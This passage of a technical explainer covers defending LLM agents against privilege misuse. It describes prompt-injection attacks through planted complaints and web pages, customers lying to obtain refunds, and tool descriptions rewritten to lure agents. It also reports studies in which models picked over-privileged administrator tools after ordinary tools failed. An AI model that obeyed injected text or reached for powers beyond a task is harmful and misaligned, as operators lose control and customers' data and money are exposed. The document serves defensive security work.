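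Six of the 11 models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 made such a choice in 53 scenarios. It picked a privileged tool immediately in only five of these, and in 35 it had already tried two ordinary tools. Failures evidently made it more likely to choose a privileged tool. Similarly, in the violations that Lee and colleagues examined closely, the agent most often took an emergency option after the normal one was blocked.

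Yang and colleagues also told some of the models to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry before escalating. This reduced over-privileged choices, but it worked less well once tools had started to fail. Training the models specifically to prefer lower privileges worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27%. General safety training did not reliably help. It made Qwen2.5-7B much less likely to carry out harmful requests, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50% to 61%.

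The agents had permission to use all six tools, so these choices were not privilege escalation in the usual sense. The simulation also favoured the privileged tools, which never failed, and the researchers had removed words such as "dangerous" from the tool descriptions, whereas real descriptions might carry a warning. Still, the study gives an operator a reason to remove unnecessary tools even from an agent that only trusted employees use. An attacker might also make the ordinary tool fail so that the agent turns to the administrator's one, though the researchers did not test this.

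### How much a tool list helps an attacker

None of these experiments shows what an attacker gains from a leak. A brief literature search found no study that ran the same attack both with and without knowledge of the agent's tool list. The closest evidence comes from three studies that withheld other information from the attacker, or withheld the tool list along with something else.

Nakash and colleagues gave their attacker the airline agent's full policy. One model identified the rules that blocked a request, and others planned what the customer should say and leave out. This attack succeeded in 70% of conversations. The rate fell to 55% without the model that analysed the policy, and to 42.5% without planning or knowledge of the policy. Knowing the rules helped because the attacker could work out which lie to tell, such as claiming to have bought insurance that would allow a cancellation.

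Reading the operator's rules raised the attack's success rate by 15 percentage points, but that figure is based on only 80 conversations per version of the attack. Removing the model that planned the deception lowered the success rate more than removing the policy analysis did. The lie about insurance works only if nobody checks it, and the airline's host program could look up the booking before cancelling it.

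In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker publishes a tool and rewrites its name and description so that agents choose it over four competing tools. Agents chose the tool about 20% of the time before the attack, and about 80% when the attacker could see the competing tools and users' requests. When the attacker could see neither, agents still chose it about 60% of the time. Some of that 20-point difference must come from seeing the requests, so seeing the tool list alone probably added less than 20 points. The attacker was also trying to promote a tool, not to make an agent run one that the operator had forbidden.

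*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports a smaller gain from knowing the names of the user and the model, which raised the injection success rate by 4.1%. Wrong guesses at the names lowered it slightly.

In all three studies, attackers without the extra information still succeeded often or lost little by not having it. But these attackers already knew what they wanted the agent to do, so the studies mostly measure how a leak affects m. A tool list might matter much more for k when an agent has an internal function that no outsider would think to ask for, like the debugging tool in PortSwigger's shop. Researchers could test this by giving the tool list to half of a group of attackers, allowing everyone the same number of attempts, and comparing how much the list helps with functions that are easy to guess and with functions that are not.

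## Enforcing permissions outside the model

Uppala's proxy can't remove a tool that the agent needs. A shop assistant that handles refunds must have a refund tool, so a program outside the model has to check whether each refund is permitted.

Suppose the assistant may refund up to $500 on a customer's own order, and a larger refund needs a manager's approval. A customer asks for $800 back on order 1182 and claims a manager has already agreed. The model writes a call for the full $800. The shop can still stop the payment through the assistant's credential, the host program that runs the call, or the payment system that receives it.

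### One refund and three checks

Whoever issues the assistant's credential can limit it before any customer starts chatting. An OAuth token, for example, can specify which system may accept it and which kinds of operation (scopes) it covers. A token for the payment system would then be useless for reading the customer database.

Scopes alone would not stop the $800 refund. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that they cover kinds of operation, not particular ones, so a scope for creating refunds allows a $5 refund and an $800 refund alike. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) mentions an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which adds structured details to an authorisation. The shop could use it to limit refunds to $500, provided the payment system checks the limit.

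A maximum for each refund doesn't limit the total, because the customer could ask for $500 and then for $300. A program has to keep a running total for the order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, covers systems that track earlier actions and shared limits. It also describes SUDP, in which a separate custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user approved a particular operation and carries it out. Because the agent never holds the credentials, they can't leak through its prompt.

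After the model writes the call, the host program compares the amount, 800, with the limit, 500, and refuses. The customer's story about the manager makes no difference, because the host doesn't read it. The host should tell the model why it refused, so that the assistant can offer to pass the request to a manager. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a customer wanted a refund on a Mastercard for an order paid with a gift card. The check blocked the call and returned the rule. The agent explained the rule, the customer accepted a refund to the gift card, and the corrected call went through.

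The tool itself can also check permissions. The security firm Quarkslab tested this on a medical assistant it had built with Claude 3 Haiku. At first, a patient could get another patient's history by asking for it by number. After the researchers told the model to show only the logged-in patient's records, the same request failed, but a hidden comment in an uploaded web page still extracted the data. They then made the tool compare the requested number with the logged-in user, and it rejected the hidden request even with the original, weaker prompt. Quarkslab's shorter version removes the patient number from the tool's parameters and reads it from the login, so the model can't choose whose records to retrieve.

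The payment system can use records that the host may not have, such as who placed the order, how much they paid and what the shop has already refunded. It also protects against calls that never pass through the host, such as those an attacker makes with a leaked credential.

| Place of the check | What it can use | What could get past it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The system, the kind of operation and perhaps a maximum | Several small refunds, or a large one if the token has only a scope |
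| Host program or tool | The tool's name, its arguments and the logged-in user | Calls made directly to the payment system |
| Payment system | The order's owner, earlier refunds and the requester's role | Refunds on other people's orders, if it can't tell who is asking |

The last gap appears whenever the assistant uses one account for everybody.

### Using the customer's identity

The agent can instead use a token issued for the person it is serving. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how this works under OAuth, in what security engineers call an on-behalf-of flow. For the refund it would go like this:

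1. The customer logs in, and the login service issues a token for that customer.
2. The agent sends the authorisation server this token together with its own credential.
3. The server issues a new token that names the customer and the agent in separate fields.
4. The agent calls the payment system with the new token. The payment system checks what this customer may do, and whether this agent may do it for them.

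An agent could instead reuse the customer's own token, but then the payment system couldn't tell the agent from the customer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and prefers the token with two identities because it leaves an auditable record. A shop could also use the second identity to set stricter limits for the assistant than for the customer, for example by letting customers close their account on the website but not through the chat.

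To see how much this shrinks the excess authority, let S be the operations that the token's scopes cover and R_u those that the payment system lets user u perform. With a shared account, the agent can perform everything in S for everyone. With a delegated token,

A = S ∩ R_u

so the excess authority A ∖ U contains only operations that the payment system wrongly allows this user. If its rules are exact, R_u = U and the excess is empty. A customer who could reach every order through a shared account can then reach only their own.

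The result depends on R_u, which OAuth does not supply. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains that scopes limit what an application may do for a user but don't define the user's own rights. The payment system still needs a rule limiting customers to refunds of up to $500 on their own orders. If customers have no accounts in the system the agent is using, as was probably true of the travel company's SharePoint, the company has to enforce such rules in its own code.

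A delegated token, like any check of the user's identity, doesn't help when the agent follows instructions in somebody else's text. Suppose a manager who may approve refunds asks an agent to summarise the day's complaints, and one complaint contains hidden instructions to refund $400 to its sender. If the agent follows them, the token correctly identifies the manager as the user, so the payment system accepts the refund as authorised. To refuse it, a program would have to compare the agent's call with what the manager asked for.

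### SEAgent's definition and its graph

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define escalation in exactly this way. If T_q is the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil the user's request q, an agent escalates when it takes an action τ such that

τ ∉ T_q

An action here can be a tool call or a message to another agent, including its arguments.

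A company has to compare the action with both T_q and U, the requester's rights. The $400 refund is in U because the manager may approve it, but a summary doesn't require it, so it is not in T_q. The customer's $800 refund is in T_q because the customer asked for it, but it is not in U.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that no program can determine T_q with certainty in advance. Their system, SEAgent, released in January 2026, approximates T_q by looking for suspicious routes between the information an agent has received and the tools it calls.

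It starts with labels. Each tool gets five:

- what it works on (local, external or physical)
- what it does (read, write or execute)
- how sensitive the operation is (low, moderate or high)
- whether its output is trusted or unfiltered
- whether its output is general or personal.

Agents get a trust label, and databases get trust and privacy labels. Because the rules refer to labels, a company that adds a tool has to label it but may not have to write a new rule.

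While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph. Users, agents, tools and databases are its points, and an arrow shows that information passed from one to another. In the manager's case, SEAgent would make its decision as follows:

1. The manager's request adds an arrow from the manager to the agent.
2. The agent reads the complaints. SEAgent adds arrows to the email tool and back, because the tool returned information.
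3. The agent writes a call to the refund tool, and SEAgent adds an arrow to that tool before running it.
4. SEAgent searches the graph for a route that a rule forbids. One of its rules blocks any route from an external tool with unfiltered output to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.
5. The complaint came from such a source and the refund is sensitive, so SEAgent blocks the call.

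A rule can also allow the call or ask the user, who may approve it once or create a permanent exception. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

That default matters for the customer's $800 refund because none of the study's four rules would stop it. The request goes directly from the customer to the agent to the refund tool, with no suspicious source involved. The shop could add a rule about the amount, but SEAgent compares arguments with text patterns, which are an awkward way to express "no more than 500".

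Another of the four rules blocks an agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. This rule would probably have stopped the theft in Zenity's demonstration, but it would also have stopped that agent's ordinary work of reading customers' histories and emailing summaries to staff. The company would need an exception for staff addresses, which SEAgent's text patterns can express.

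### What SEAgent blocked and what it cost

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections hidden in the data that agents read. The injections succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also blocked every attack in a second set, including some hidden in a database of reference documents. The researchers found no large benchmark for attacks through untrusted agents, so they worked through a single case in which a web-search agent sent another agent a request to unlock the user's front door.

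The SEAgent paper lists malicious users as a threat but doesn't test that case. SEAgent keeps each user's history separate so that a guest's text can't affect the owner's session. This doesn't stop a customer who asks for more than they're allowed in their own session, as in Tenable's attack.

Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure how often SEAgent mistook a harmless task for an attack. It had no false positives on tasks that needed one or two tools. On tasks that needed at least three, the rate was 5.1%, or two cases. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove these false alarms but also let an attacker's text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

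The effect on the agent's work is harder to judge. SEAgent clears the conversation after each round and uses a model to choose which earlier entries to bring back, along with their arrows in the graph. With this memory on, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. The researchers call the difference modest, but the share fell from 74% to 50% on two-tool tasks and rose on the others.

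Checking the rules took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, so most of the delay came from the memory. It raised the average time for one-tool tasks from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds and the number of tokens by about a third. In longer conversations between several agents, the memory used 32% to 39% fewer tokens than keeping the whole history. But the researchers had switched off the security rules in that test, so its good completion rates don't show whether the rules interfere with legitimate work.

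### Progent and Prompt Flow Integrity

SEAgent allows any call that its rules don't cover. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and blocks a call unless a rule allows it. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on that tool's arguments.

In Progent, a model writes the rules for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. If an instruction in one of the messages leads the agent to try to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

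An injection could also try to make the model add such a rule. Progent therefore compares the set of calls allowed now, P, with the proposed set, P′. If P′ ⊆ P, the change only narrows the agent's permissions and takes effect immediately. Otherwise, it needs approval. Injected text can't influence the comparison because it is made by a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of rule updates needed approval, and in the main test the researchers approved them all automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% rate therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, and the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval contributed little. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules, the rate fell to zero.

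Progent assumes the user is honest. If the customer asks for $800, the model might write a rule that allows an $800 refund. To prevent this, the shop would have to put its limit in a fixed, human-written policy, which Shi and colleagues call a generic policy. Progent applies this policy first, and no rule written for a task can override its refusals. Unlike SEAgent, Progent can compare numbers, so the limit takes one short rule.

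*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes PFI, a system that uses two agents to keep untrusted text away from the one with full permissions. The trusted agent plans the work and has a token for every tool. The untrusted agent reads outside text, and its token opens only public or harmless resources.

When the manager asks for a summary of the complaints, the trusted agent receives a placeholder such as "#DATA0" instead of the complaint text. It passes the placeholder to the untrusted agent, which reads the complaints and writes the summary. The hidden instruction reaches only the untrusted agent, which can't issue refunds. The trusted agent can use a placeholder as an argument without reading the data it represents, but PFI alerts the user if that would put untrusted data into a sensitive call.

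Kim and colleagues report no successful attacks on AgentDojo, but they counted an attack as blocked if PFI alerted the user, which assumes the user would have refused. PFI also raises an average of 1.5 alerts per task during harmless work, and a user who gets used to approving them may approve an attack.

| System | What someone has to write | Who wrote it in the tests | Injection success on AgentDojo | Effect on the agent's work |
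|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Labels, and rules about routes | Researchers wrote the rules; a model proposed labels and people corrected them | 39.1% → 0% | Correct tool calls on API-Bank: 73.0% → 68.3% |
| Progent | Rules about tools and arguments | A model, plus a general rule from the researchers allowing harmless read-only tools | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little or no loss, according to Shi and colleagues |
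| PFI (GPT-4o) | Access levels for tools, and a list of trusted sources | Researchers, after inspecting 75 tools | 39.4% → 0% | Completed tasks on AgentDojo: 81.4% → 61.9% |

The three starting rates are similar, but the Progent and PFI teams each changed the benchmark somewhat, so small differences between the systems mean little. PFI clearly reduced the number of completed tasks the most. It also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens. In about three quarters of the lost tasks that Kim and colleagues examined, the trusted agent had mishandled the placeholders or asked the untrusted agent for the wrong thing. They tested models from 2024, and newer ones might do better.

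All three results concern outsiders who plant text for the agent to read. They provide little evidence about a user who reads a leaked tool list and asks for something forbidden. The ownership check and the $500 limit provide most of the protection against that user.

### Separate agents for separate access levels

PFI's two tokens are one way to follow OWASP's advice to use several agents when tasks need different levels of access. A shop, for example, could give its customers' assistant a credential that can refund up to $500, and give a separate agent for managers one with a higher limit. A leak from the customers' assistant would then reveal only that assistant's tools.

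The Bedrock case showed that separation fails if a supervisor passes customers' requests to every agent. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) compared agent designs in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. In their test, a user got ordinary support and then urged the agent to delete user accounts, claiming a manager's verbal approval. They ran each design 60 times across six models and counted a run as safe if the agent refused or escalated the request and nothing destructive happened.

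| Design | Safe runs | Administrator's tools out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 58.3% | No |
| A coordinator that can contact every specialist agent | 95% | No |
| A coordinator limited to the specialists this session may use | 100% | Yes |
| The company's own product, Skilder | 100% | Yes |

The specialists refused much more often than the single agent, but the administrator's tools remained accessible. Limiting the coordinator blocked access to them regardless of the model's output. Stettler and colleagues work for Skilder and tested a simulation of its permission checks, but their table suggests that a company can get the same protection in this case by restricting an ordinary coordinator.

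The assistant has to send some requests to a manager, such as the customer's request for $800. If it forwards the customer's message, the managers' agent will read text written by someone outside the company, as Agentforce did in the PipeLeak attack. The shop can reduce this risk by sending the agent only the order number and the amount, which code can check, and showing the customer's explanation only to the manager.

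### After a prompt has leaked

Rewriting a leaked prompt doesn't change the agent's permissions. If the prompt or a tool definition contained a credential, the company should revoke it first, then issue a new one and store it where the model can't read it. A new credential placed in the rewritten prompt would leak the same way. Any other programs that use the old credential will stop working until the company finds and updates them.

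The next step is to review each tool that the leaked text names. Tests of the refund tool would include an $800 refund, a refund on another customer's order, and two refunds that together exceed the limit. These tests should call the tool directly, because a refusal by the model is weak evidence that the tool itself would refuse. A tool that customers don't need, such as PortSwigger's debugging function, should be removed. If other agents also use a tool, each of them needs the same check.

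The company should then search its logs for calls to those tools. The search should start from the date when the text first went into the prompt, because someone may have extracted it long before anyone noticed. Useful signs include:

- refunds above the limit, or several on one order
- one user requesting many different order numbers
- calls to a tool that customers had never used before
- a run of refused calls followed by a successful one.

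The host's logs aren't enough if a credential leaked, because an attacker may have contacted the payment system directly. The payment system's logs would show those calls. With a shared account, these logs may show only that "the assistant" made a refund, while with a delegated token they also identify the customer. Even then, they might name an innocent manager if the instructions came from a planted complaint, so the company should also record what the agent had read before each call.

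### Objections to written policies

Writing policies takes work. Kim and colleagues inspected 75 tools by hand, and a large company may have many more. A model can do part of this work, as Progent shows. When Ji and colleagues had a model and people label 80 tools independently, their labels agreed closely overall (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). Companies have also already settled many of the most important rules. If a shop already limits refunds to $500, putting that limit in the prompt instead of the payment system saves very little work.

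Policies can also be wrong. In the labelling test, agreement was lowest for sensitivity, at 0.77. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while people rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. Under the model's rating, SEAgent's rule about external text would not have applied to that tool. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. It adds that hostile text could lead Progent to relax those rules, though the paper seems to describe an earlier version of Progent, without the approval step.

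A wrong rule is easier to deal with than an unreliable model because it gives the same answer every time, so a tester can find the mistake and a developer can correct it. Shi and colleagues found that most of Progent's failures on a second benchmark, where 3.9% of attacks succeeded, involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust could block all of those attacks, but a company that has just installed an unfamiliar tool may not know whether to trust it.

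The most serious objection is that these rules make agents less useful, though some do so much more than others. With PFI, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did unprotected, and many companies would refuse to accept that loss. PFI's placeholders interfere with legitimate work because legitimate and hostile emails arrive in the same way. A limit on refunds avoids this problem because it blocks only payments that the shop had already decided not to make.

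*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) supports this for ordinary business rules. It tested agents on airline and retail tasks with hundreds of lines of policy on bookings, cancellations and refunds. Every agent had the policy in its prompt, and in some tests a separate program also enforced it. In the conversations where the program blocked a call, the agents complied better with the policy and still completed as many tasks, probably because they could correct the call and try again, like the agent with the gift-card refund.
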